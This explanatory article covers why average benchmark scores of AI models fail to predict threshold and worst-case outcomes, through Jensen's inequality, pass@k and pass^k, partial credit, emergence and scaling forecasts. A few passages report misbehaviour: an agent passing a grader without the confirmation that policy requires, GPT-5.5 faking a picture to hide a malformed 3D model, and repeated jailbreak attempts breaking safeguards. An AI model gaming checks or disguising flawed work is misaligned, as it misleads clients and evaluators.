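# Why average scores of AI models can fail to predict outcomes set by thresholds and worst cases

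## How answers become an average, and an average becomes an outcome

An AI evaluation tests a model on a set of questions or tasks. A benchmark is an evaluation that many people share so that they can compare models. Evaluators nearly always report an aggregate metric, a single number that summarizes a model's results over many test items. This number is usually the mean, so a model that gets 900 of 1,000 questions right scores 90%.

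Many of the outcomes people want from a model depend on a threshold or on the tail. A threshold is a level at which the outcome or the decision changes abruptly. For example, a tax return is wrong even if nine of its ten entries are correct. The tail is the rare and extreme end of a distribution of results, here usually the worst results. A company that lets a model handle a million payments cares a great deal about the worst one. Two models can have the same average score but differ widely in whether they meet a threshold and in how bad their worst results are. The reasons are mostly arithmetic, and they begin with how evaluators calculate the average.

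### From single answers to a headline score

Many recent evaluations test agents, which are models that act through software tools instead of only answering questions. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 tasks in maintaining computer systems, such as recovering a damaged database or removing a dead machine from a cluster. It tested 18 configurations, each a model plus the program it runs in, with three attempts at every task. After each attempt, a grading program checks the state of the machines, such as whether the service works again or whether the repair survives a restart. On most tasks, the attempt's score is the weighted fraction of checks it passed, from 0 to 1. A configuration's score on a task is the mean of its three attempts, and its headline score is the mean of its 12 task scores. The best configuration, Anthropic's Fable 5 in the Claude Code program,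 scored 89.2%.

Each of these steps discards information. Turning an attempt's checks into a fraction hides which checks failed. Over all configurations, the agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again but only 38.9% of the checks on cleaning up afterwards, though all the cleanup checks came from two tasks. Averaging the attempts hides how the failures were spread across them. Attempts scoring 1, 1 and 0.4 have a mean of 0.8, and so do three attempts scoring 0.8 each, even though none of those three finished the job. Averaging the tasks hides which ones went badly. Fable 5 averaged 89.2%, but 28 of its 36 attempts (77.8%) were perfect, and it never produced a perfect result on two of the tasks.

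Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe the same process statistically. An agent has some probability of success on each task, which can't be observed directly but can be estimated from repeated attempts. The probabilities for all the tasks form a distribution, and the headline score estimates only the mean of that distribution. In their small example, an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on three quarters of the tasks and 0.8 on the rest. The mean is 0.35, although the agent doesn't have that success rate on any task.

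Their real data have the same feature. They compared a Qwen model before and after another round of training, on about 100 tasks in each of five lines of business. In banking support, the mean success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. Of the 104 banking tasks, 69 improved, 28 got worse and 7 stayed the same. Only 46 of these changes were large enough to distinguish from chance, so some of the 28 are probably noise. The mean rose in all five lines of business, though in each one between 16 and 30 tasks had a lower success rate than before. A customer whose work consists of those tasks would have reason to doubt that the model had improved.

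Changes from one run to the next can cancel out in the same way. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), several models attempted 50 tasks repeatedly. Depending on the model, results varied between repeats on 18% to 46% of the tasks, but the mean over all tasks moved by 0.03 or less.

### The outcome function

An outcome function is the rule that turns a model's pattern of successes and failures into the result someone cares about. The mean is one such rule. Another requires every attempt to succeed, and a third requires at least one to succeed.

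The rule for combining runs into a score can matter more than the choice of model. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated working day as an employee. The best agent, Astra 6.2, passed 68.2% of tasks on a single run. Over three runs, it passed 84.0% of tasks at least once and 50.0% all three times. The 84.0% is the relevant figure for someone who can review three drafts and pick a good one. Barres and colleagues stress the 50.0%, because an agent at work gets one attempt at the day and its emails reach customers before anyone can choose among versions.

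Rankings can also change with the scoring rule. In the table that Gao and colleagues published, three neighbouring models in the middle each beat the other two under a different rule. Composer 2.5 has the highest mean of the three, at 72.6%. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the most perfect attempts, 23 of 36. Kimi K2.7 Code has the most tasks with at least one perfect attempt, 9 of 12. All three orderings come from the same runs, though the margins are tiny and would be poor grounds for buying any of these models.

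Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, makes this complaint about public rankings in general. One set of logs can yield a success rate for the existing mix of tasks, one that weights every software project equally, or one adjusted for cost. These rates measure different things, and people who publish rankings rarely state which one they used.

### Jensen's inequality

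Biologists run into the same mathematical problem. Denny (2019), in *Performance in a variable world*, describes an imaginary animal with a metabolic rate of 4.8 watts per kilogram at a steady 26°C. If its body temperature instead alternates between 21°C at night and 31°C by day, the average temperature is still 26°C, but the average metabolic rate is lower than 4.8. The curve that links rate to temperature bends downward there, so the warm half of the day raises the rate less than the cold half lowers it. Denny notes that this is informally called the fallacy of the average. Its formal name is Jensen's inequality, after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen.

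For AI models, put success rates in place of temperatures. Let p be a model's success rate on a task, and let f(p) be what that rate is worth to the user. The user gets the mean of f(p) over the tasks. A reader who has only the headline score can work out f(mean of p). Jensen's inequality relates the two:

- If f is convex (it bends upward), the mean of f(p) is at least f(mean of p).
- If f is concave (it bends downward), the mean of f(p) is at most f(mean of p).
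- If f is a straight line, f(p) = a + bp, the two are equal however the success rates spread out.

The average of f(p) is guaranteed to equal f of the average p only when f is a straight line. With other functions, the two can still be equal by coincidence or because p is the same on every task. A pass mark, where f jumps from 0 to 1 at some level, is neither convex nor concave, so the outcome predicted from the headline average can be too high or too low.

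Denny's rule of thumb estimates the gap as half the curvature of f at the mean times the variance of p, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The rule works well when the spread is small and badly when it is wide. *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality* (2017) gives a lower and an upper bound on the gap, each equal to a constant times the variance. The gap comes from a bend in the outcome function combined with a spread in the results, so it disappears if either is absent.

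### Two systems that both score 90%

Suppose system A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while system B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Both have a mean score of 90%.

On a randomly chosen task, system A succeeds five times in a row with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 59%. System B does so with probability 90%, because it always succeeds on nine in ten task types. But B always fails on the other 10%, however often the user tries, while there are no task types on which A always fails.

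| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 90% | 90% |
| Five successes in a row on one random task | 59% | 90% |
| At least one success in five tries on one random task | 99.999% | 90% |
| Task types never served | none | 10% |
| Variance of the success rate between tasks | 0 | 0.09 |

A firm that runs the same jobs every night would want B, because it would find out within a week which jobs fail and give those to people. A public office that has to serve every kind of applicant would want A, and would tell applicants to try again. The five-in-a-row result also depends on repeating the same task. If the five jobs are different tasks, each drawn at random, B's chance of completing all five falls to 59% as well, because each draw has a one-in-ten chance of being a task it can't do.

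Jensen's inequality explains the table's second row. The outcome function, f(p) = p⁵, bends upward. System A has no spread, so its outcome is exactly f(0.9), which is 0.59. System B has a variance of 0.09, and its outcome is 0.90, which is 0.31 higher. The rule of thumb gives a gap of 0.66, more than twice the actual gap, because success rates of 0 and 1 are about as wide a spread as possible. The firm limits on the gap are 0.26 and 0.73.

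An evaluator who runs each task once cannot tell the two systems apart, since both pass about 90 tasks in 100. An evaluator who runs each task twice can, because A's two results will disagree on about 18% of the tasks and B's on none.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) objects to accuracy because it has the same value for an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks and for one that fails at random. The paper proposes a consistency score, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, which is 0.64 for A and 1, the maximum, for B. The score is informative, but it shouldn't be taken as a measure of quality, because B scores 1 partly by failing consistently on some tasks.

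Real systems rarely differ as sharply as A and B, but some show milder versions of the same patterns. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two sets of questions on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. On the tables, the models tended to give consistent results on any one question, with larger differences between questions, which is the pattern of B. On the arguments, results varied more within a question and less between questions, which is closer to A.

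A quantile is another simple way to bring out such a difference. It is the level below which a stated share of the results falls. Line up the tasks from worst to best and look one twentieth of the way along: system A's success rate there is 90%, and system B's is zero. (Conditional value at risk, the mean loss over the worst stated fraction of cases, carries the same idea further.)

### Sampling error

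A mean score is also only an estimate, because different questions or another run would have given a slightly different number. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for the standard error when each answer is either right or wrong. For a score s on n questions, the standard error is the square root of s(1 − s)/n, and an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score should contain the true value about 95% of the time. A score of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3 points, so the interval runs from about 84% to 96%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is just under 1 point.

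The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many tests include several questions about the same passage of text. On one such test, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times the naive figure. The interval also relies on the central limit theorem, which applies to large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and agent benchmarks are often that small.

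The variance of a mean score comes partly from differences between tasks and partly from chance within each task, and running the same tasks again reduces only the second part. If a test has 100 tasks drawn from a much larger pool, and each is run ten times, the formula that Milletarì and Kundu derive gives a standard error of about 1 point for system A. For system B it stays at 3 points, because B gets the same result every time it repeats a task, so the extra runs add no information. These figures apply to estimates of success over the whole pool. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call this generalized accuracy and distinguish it from benchmark accuracy, which covers only the fixed list of questions. A single run of that list would measure system B's benchmark accuracy exactly.

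Close rankings are often unreliable by this arithmetic. Huang compared all 45 pairs of the ten highest-scoring entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. He declared a winner only if the gap was at least 2 points and its 95% interval excluded zero. Five pairs had a stable winner and 39 were too close to call.

Asking more questions reduces sampling error but doesn't account for the outcome function. With a million questions, run once each, we would know that A and B both average 90.0%, but a buyer still wouldn't know which to choose.

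### When the mean is the right number

In many cases, the mean is exactly what a buyer needs. Suppose a firm sends a model 10,000 jobs, drawn independently from the same mix of tasks as the test. Each success earns a dollar and each failure costs nothing. The outcome function is then a straight line, and the expected total is $9,000 with either system. The actual total will almost always be within $100 of that.

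The plain mean works here mainly because every job is worth the same. If some jobs are worth more than others, the firm needs a weighted mean, with weights that match its own business and not the benchmark's. Independence affects how far the total is likely to fall from its expected value. If all 10,000 jobs were the same task, system B's expected total would still be $9,000, but the firm would face a nine-in-ten chance of $10,000 and a one-in-ten chance of nothing. A firm that could not survive earning nothing would be foolish to choose a system by its mean.

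Human review can also bring a job closer to these conditions. When a programmer reads every suggestion before accepting it, most failures waste about the same amount of time, a few minutes each. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable when it works alone.

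### Where the mean goes wrong

The failures come in seven main forms. When work counts only if it clears a pass mark, such as meeting every requirement, a model can earn high average partial credit but finish few jobs. When a task is long or has to succeed repeatedly, small failure rates compound. Researchers measure repeated success with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into kinds such as harmful and harmless, acts at one cut-off, but some of its most popular scores average over every possible cut-off. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) points out that a good overall score can conceal severe harm to a weak group. This is why researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst.

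A changed setting brings a different mix of tasks, and *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) works out a baseline case in which the average error users meet, measured as a variance, is twice what a benchmark with equal weights would show. A rare disaster barely moves a mean, so an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still look respectable. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score. Whether a model has a dangerous capability depends on the best performance anyone can get out of it. A model may therefore be able to reach a capability threshold even if its average over ordinary attempts is well below that threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that a developer or regulator has said will trigger stronger safeguards.

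## Partial credit and pass marks

Suppose a job has ten requirements and counts as complete only if a model meets all of them. If the model meets each one with probability p, independently of the others, its average partial credit is p, but it completes the job with probability p¹⁰. A model that meets each requirement 90% of the time completes 35% of jobs. At 95% it completes 60%, and at 99% it completes 90%.

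The curve is nearly flat at the bottom and steep at the top. Raising the success rate on each requirement from 50% to 70% adds 20 points of partial credit, but the share of work that is complete only rises from 0.1% to 2.8%. Raising it from 90% to 99% adds 9 points of partial credit, and the share of complete work rises by 56 points. Someone who follows only the partial score will overrate the early models and then underestimate how quickly the later ones become useful.

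### When errors come together

Errors are rarely independent. The table gives the range of possibilities for ten requirements.

| Success on each requirement | Complete work if errors coincide as little as possible | If errors are independent | If errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 99% |

A model that gets 90% of the parts right in ten-part jobs makes one error per job on average. If the errors are spread evenly, every job contains one error and none is fully correct. If they are concentrated in as few jobs as possible, one job in ten is entirely wrong and the other nine are perfect.

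Errors tend to fall on the same jobs when some jobs are harder than others. If a model meets 99% of the requirements on four fifths of its jobs and 54% on the rest, its average is still 90%, but it completes 72% of its jobs, about twice as many as it would if its errors were independent. This is Jensen's inequality again, with p¹⁰ as the outcome function. Errors tend to spread across jobs when meeting one requirement makes another harder to meet, as when a report must cover a long list of points and also stay under a word limit.

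### Scoring the same answers both ways

*HEPToolBench 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) tests whether language models can operate the software that physicists use to simulate particle collisions. Its 28 tasks include writing the instructions for a simulation and working out from a log why a run failed. The test covered 42 deployments, each a model on a particular server. Each deployment answered every task once, with no tools and no chance to see whether its answer worked. A fixed program gave each answer partial credit between 0 and 1, and separately passed or failed it by checking the fields critical to the task. An answer with the right particles but the wrong beam energy would earn a good deal of credit and still fail.

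The highest-scoring failing answer scored 0.96, and the lowest-scoring passing answer scored 0.79. No single cut-off on the partial score could separate passing from failing answers, because passing depended on which parts were wrong as well as how many. On 14 of the 28 tasks, every answer that scored below 0.95 failed.

GPT-4.1 had the highest mean score, 0.945, and passed 19 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passed the most tasks, 20, with a mean of 0.934. That one-task difference is too small to matter, because results on individual tasks varied between runs. When Singh and Vempati ran ten of the deployments five more times, 49 of the 280 combinations of deployment and task switched between pass and fail at least once, while the mean scores barely changed. The stronger result is that GPT-4.1 passed only 68% of the tasks despite its mean of 0.945. The models tested were mostly open-weight, many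 of them small, and included no Claude model and nothing from OpenAI's GPT-5 or GPT-6 series, so these scores and pass rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

Singh and Vempati also found a way to raise the pass rate without changing the models. They wrote five of the requests in two versions. In one, the model had to write commands in the physics software's own language. In the other, it filled in named fields, and ordinary code turned the fields into commands. The mean score roughly doubled, from 0.418 to 0.902, while passes rose more than sevenfold, from 21 to 159 out of 210. This fits the arithmetic of pass marks, since the code took over requirements that the model would otherwise have had to meet. A model that meets each of ten requirements 95% of the time completes 60% of its jobs. If code reliably handles five of those requirements, the model completes 77%.

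Some of the gain came from more lenient grading, because the grader ignored stray formatting around the fields but not around the commands. Singh and Vempati applied the lenient rule to both versions on 17 deployments whose stored answers could be rechecked. They counted 11 passes out of 85 for commands and 72 for fields, a smaller but still large advantage for fields.

The data also allow a rough test of whether the two kinds of fault are independent. Of 336 answers in the command language, 302 had a fault of syntax or format and 187 had wrong or missing physics. If the faults were independent, about 15 answers would have had neither, but 30 passed. So the faults seem to coincide, perhaps because weak models make both kinds. The result depends on the labels, though. If a missing value doesn't count as a physics error, only 41 answers have one, and the number of passes expected under independence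 is almost exactly the 30 observed.

A pass mark can itself be wrong. In an earlier release, two of the graders failed answers for breaking conventions that were not in the prompts, such as the name of an output folder. After Singh and Vempati corrected this, one task went from no passes to four.

### Work that a client would accept

For much paid work, the pass mark is the client's acceptance. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects, including architecture, product design and game development, along with the professionals' finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

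Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project. These were often inadequate, especially for design, because work could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards. They therefore asked three evaluators for an overall verdict and took the majority view. The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. A finer measure could show progress even among agents that failed nearly every project. Evaluators compared two agents' work at a time and chose whichever was closer to being acceptable, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. With the human professionals fixed at 1,000, the agents ranged from 411 to 509, and newer models generally did better.

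Rejected work often had only one kind of fault recorded. About 46% of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupted or unusable files and 15% were inconsistent, for instance showing a house that changed from one view to the next. If those faults were independent, about a quarter of the deliverables would have avoided all four, yet no agent passed more than 2.5% of projects. Perhaps few deliverables really had several kinds of fault, or evaluators may not have recorded other faults once they found a fatal one.

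The automation rate has since risen fast. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, up from a previous best of 4.2%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better models explain only part of the rise, because for the July tests the Center for AI Safety also gave the agents more professional software and added a second agent that criticized the work before delivery.

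If every project consisted of ten independent requirements, success rates of about 69%, 83% and 92% on each requirement would produce automation rates of 2.5%, 15.8% and 41.3%. Real projects don't divide this neatly, and the success rates are not measured, but the example shows how fairly steady progress on the parts of a job could lead to a sixteenfold increase in finished work.

Human evaluation is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted its cut-off until its pass rate on older models matched the human one, about 3%. But the judge was far too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human evaluators passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when they passed 8.3%. Its ranking of the models still agreed closely with the human one, so it was useful for comparing models, but it overstated how much work a client would accept. In one project,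 GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom. The 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was malformed, which a judge could only discover by opening the file and looking at it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar gap when its staff tested models on their own daily work. They gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring rubric, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the newest two, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though those two led its general index of AI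 capabilities.

### Are sudden abilities an effect of scoring?

The same arithmetic is behind an older dispute about how abilities appear as models get larger. In 2022, researchers described some abilities as "emergent" because small models scored near zero or near chance on certain tasks, while larger models abruptly did well. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that some of these jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric and from tests with too few questions.

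Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and an answer with any wrong token scores zero. Five models of increasing size get each token right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. If errors are independent, they get the whole answer right 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9% of the time. On a test of 100 questions, each of the two smallest models would more likely than not score zero. A chart of the scores would start near zero and then rise suddenly. Scoring each answer by its share of correct tokens would turn the same results into a straight line. Asking many thousands of questions would reveal the small models' rare successes.

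Other researchers replied that some jumps remain when the metric changes. Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that performance on certain tasks stays at chance until a model's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls below a particular level. They found this with continuous metrics too. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some improvements remained "stubbornly emergent". Both sides can be right about different tasks, since the 2023 argument was not that scoring causes every jump.

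All-or-nothing scoring also can't explain every irregular result. On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, or improve for a while and then decline. The pass mark alone can't cause this, because if a model gets better at each token of every question, and errors are independent, its share of fully correct answers must rise.

### How log-likelihood becomes accuracy

One candidate is the way multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into marks. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed this calculation step by step for five families of models on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the score tracked the amount of computation used in training, comparing the models within a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, they found the following:

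1. The calculation begins with the log-likelihood of the correct answer, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer out of everything it could write. On about 90% of the questions, this had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation.
2. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself. This leaves the order of the models unchanged, so a correlation based on ranks stays the same.
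3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct answer's share. Now only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75.
4. The model's answer is the option with the largest share, and it scores 1 if that option is correct and 0 if not. The correlation dropped again.

Predictability falls most at step 3, where the wrong options enter the calculation. Suppose the correct answer to a four-option question has 40% of the probability. If the other three options have 20% each, the model gets the question right. If one of them has all of the remaining 60%, the model gets it wrong. Forecasting the mark therefore requires forecasting the probability of each wrong option as well as the right one.

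More training can turn a right answer into a wrong one even as the log-likelihood of the correct answer improves. For example, if the probability of the correct answer doubles from 2% to 4% while that of a tempting wrong option rises from 1% to 5%, the model becomes more likely to produce the correct text but now chooses the wrong option. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, with enormous variation from one question to another. These shifts don't cancel out over a large test, because accuracy isn't a straight-line function of the probabilities.

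This complicates the 2023 advice to use smoother metrics. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the options' shares, is continuous, but it was about as hard to predict as the shares themselves, because the shares already depend on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. Smoothness doesn't help much unless the metric leaves out those options or the forecaster models them.

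These experiments are dated. The models had at most 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and many current tests ask for written answers or finished work rather than a choice from listed options.

### Forecasting scores since 2025

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size or training computation. Pretraining loss follows such laws well, but scores on particular tasks often don't. Lourie and colleagues reexamined 46 tasks from a 2024 study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, fell, reversed direction, bounced around or had no trend. In the 2024 study itself, results averaged over dozens of tasks were easier to predict than results on a single task. A good forecast of the average can therefore be little help to a firm that needs one particular task done, because most of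 the forecasts for individual tasks may still be poor.

Small changes in method also affected the results. On a test of common-sense questions, as scale increased, scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but improved steadily in another's. The two groups used different models and different numbers of answer options.

Later results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training computation when the ratio of training text to model size is fixed. That condition may explain part of the disagreement, because Lourie and colleagues used models with more varied training.

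*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to make the forecasts instead of using simple formulas. The network receives a model's past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens rather than their average, because averaging loses useful information. The network's mean error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

Neither method solves the hardest case, in which every small model scores zero and there is no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) keep the strict pass mark and make the questions easier. One of their methods gives the model the first part of a worked solution as a hint, from none of it to all of it in steps of a tenth. With a long enough hint, small models begin to get answers right, and their accuracy rises smoothly as the hint grows. The researchers fit a single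 curve relating accuracy to hint length and model size, then use it to predict how accurate a large model will be without a hint.

The main test was to forecast the accuracy of a model trained with a thousand times as much computation as the largest model in the fit. The models came from a series that differed mainly in scale. Here the hints came from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced the choice of each token. The large model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The hinted forecast was within 3 points of that score, while a standard scaling law was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and three benchmarks, hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. One standard forecast, fitted to just two small models, was nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%.

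The method needs worked solutions, and van Adrichem and colleagues tested it only on questions that a model answers in one turn. It might work for long projects if an agent starts partway through a successful attempt, but they haven't tested this. The method is also sensitive to chance differences between training runs. When they used one run at each size instead of averaging several, the mean error in the main series rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

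### When a jump in the score is a jump in value

Van Adrichem and colleagues object to using answer probabilities in place of accuracy, because a smoother metric may be easier to forecast but still be the wrong one to forecast. One of their experiments supports this objection. They ranked models with near-zero accuracy by the probability each gave to the worked solutions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this ranking agreed only weakly with the ranking by accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, the agreement was slightly worse than chance.

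The 2023 argument shows convincingly that a sudden rise in passes doesn't have to come from a sudden change inside the model, but the rise can still be real. If a client pays only for finished jobs, a model that goes from finishing 3% of them to 35% is worth more than ten times as much, however gradually its accuracy on each requirement improved. For that client, the discontinuous metric is the accurate one. Researchers who want early warning of the change also need a smoother measure, which is a good reason to publish both, as Mazeika and colleagues did with their Elo ratings and automation rates.

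A strict pass mark can be too harsh when someone can repair the work. A faulty draft is then worth as much as the finished job minus the effort of finding and fixing the fault, which varies a great deal. In the physics software that Singh and Vempati tested, an answer with a misspelled particle name fails, but the program stops immediately and a physicist can correct the name in a minute, so the answer is nearly as useful as a pass. An answer that enters the total collision energy as the energy of each beam also fails, but this mistake can be harder to notice because the simulation can run normally and produce results for the wrong experiment.

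## Repeated runs and long tasks

A pass mark applies to a single attempt, but users often depend on several. A programmer who asks for eight versions of a function needs only one to work, while an airline whose agent handles the same refund request eight times a day needs all eight to be handled correctly. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averaged over tasks.

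### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for customer service. In their test, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes shop orders or flight bookings in a database. Suppose an evaluator runs one task n times and c of the runs succeed. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates for that task are:

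- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The first is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, and the second is the share that contain at least one. The evaluator then averages each over the tasks. An imaginary agent with four runs on each of four tasks might produce these results:

| Task | Successes in 4 runs | Success rate | pass^2 | pass@2 |
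|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change an address | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Return an item | 3 | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Exchange two items | 1 | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Split a payment | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 50% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

For the returned item, both runs succeed in three of the six possible pairs, so pass^2 is 50%. Squaring the 75% success rate would give 56%, which is too high because it also counts pairs in which the same run appears twice.

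The table gives a 37.5% chance of two successes in a row, higher than the 25% obtained by squaring the average of 50%. By Jensen's inequality, pass^k is higher than the k-th power of the mean unless every task has the same success rate. For k = 2, the gap is exactly the variance of the success rates between tasks, and pass@2 is lower than the value calculated from the mean (75% here) by the same amount. When tasks differ in difficulty, repeated successes are therefore more common than they would be if every task had the mean success rate, but extra attempts help less.

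In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shopping tasks in a single run and about 25% in all of eight runs. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have completed about 2% in all eight. On CoworkerBench, Astra 6.2 passed all three runs on 50% of the tasks and failed all three on 16%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, those figures would have been 32% and 3%.

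The 25% figure applies to eight customers with the same request. For eight different requests, each drawn at random, the chance is about 2%, as with system B's varied jobs.

Both measures also depend on a person or program checking the work. Several attempts help a programmer who has tests to show which version works. A user who can't tell good answers from bad ones and picks one at random succeeds only at the single-run rate, however high pass@k is. With pass^k, the grader's mistakes compound. A grader that wrongly fails 1% of good runs at random would give a perfect agent a pass^8 score of 92%. Graders can also pass runs that should fail. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can pass their check without asking the customer for the confirmation that company policy requires.

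When answers are graded on a scale instead of pass or fail, the counterpart of pass^k is a worst-of-k score. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test that grades answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors, uses this measure. The evaluator takes the lowest score in every group of k answers to a question and averages these minimums. Three attempts scoring 1, 1 and 0.4 have a mean of 0.8, a worst-of-2 score of 0.6 and a worst-of-3 score of 0.4, while three attempts scoring 0.8 each get 0.8 on all three measures. The measure suits medical advice because a patient who gets a bad answer gains nothing from the good answers other people received. But random grading errors lower it even if the answers are equally good, because the lowest score then goes to whichever answer was graded most harshly.

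### How quickly extra attempts stop helping

On a task with success rate p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. At p = 0.5, it is 0.2% after nine attempts. The average of this chance over many tasks often shrinks much more slowly. Researchers who gave models repeated attempts at mathematics problems measured pass@k, the average chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They found that −log(pass@k) followed a power law, a constant times k^(−b). Others found the same law for repeated attempts to make models break their safety rules. When pass@k is near 1, −log(pass@k) nearly equals the remaining failure rate. If b is 0.5, cutting that rate tenfold takes a hundred times as many attempts.

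Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain this pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. Let g(p) be the density of single-attempt success rates p across tasks. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, −log(pass@k) is proportional to k^(−b) for large k if and only if g(p) is proportional to p^(b − 1) for p near zero. The power law in the average therefore comes from the distribution of tasks the model almost never solves, and a smaller b means there are more of these tasks.

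In a simple case, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so b is 1. The mean success rate is 50%, and the average chance that k attempts all fail is 1/(k + 1). After nine attempts that chance is 10%, about 50 times as high as for a model that succeeds half the time on every task. The model soon solves the easy tasks, so after many attempts nearly all the remaining failures are on tasks with tiny success rates.

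The data fit this account. On 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, the failure rate on each item fell exponentially with repeated attempts, even where the average followed a power law. The average for one small model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law on the harmful requests, because attackers broke its safeguards on every request within the allowed attempts and so there was no tail of nearly impossible items.

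The theorem requires a continuous spread of success rates. If a model has no chance of solving 5% of tasks, pass@k levels off at 95% and no power law holds. A finite test can't easily distinguish impossible tasks from very hard ones, because a task with no successes in 100 runs might have a success rate of zero or of one in a thousand. The difference hardly affects the mean, but it could determine whether a thousand attempts are worth running.

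The same algebra, with success and failure swapped, shows that pass^k for large k depends on how many tasks have a failure rate close to zero. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, pass^9 is 10%, and nearly all of that comes from tasks the model almost never fails.

### Accuracy and reliability

Agreement between runs is only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and calculated twelve metrics in four groups.

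| Group | What its metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the mix of actions, in the order of actions and in cost |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool faults, changes to the environment or rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a Brier score that combines the two |
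| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

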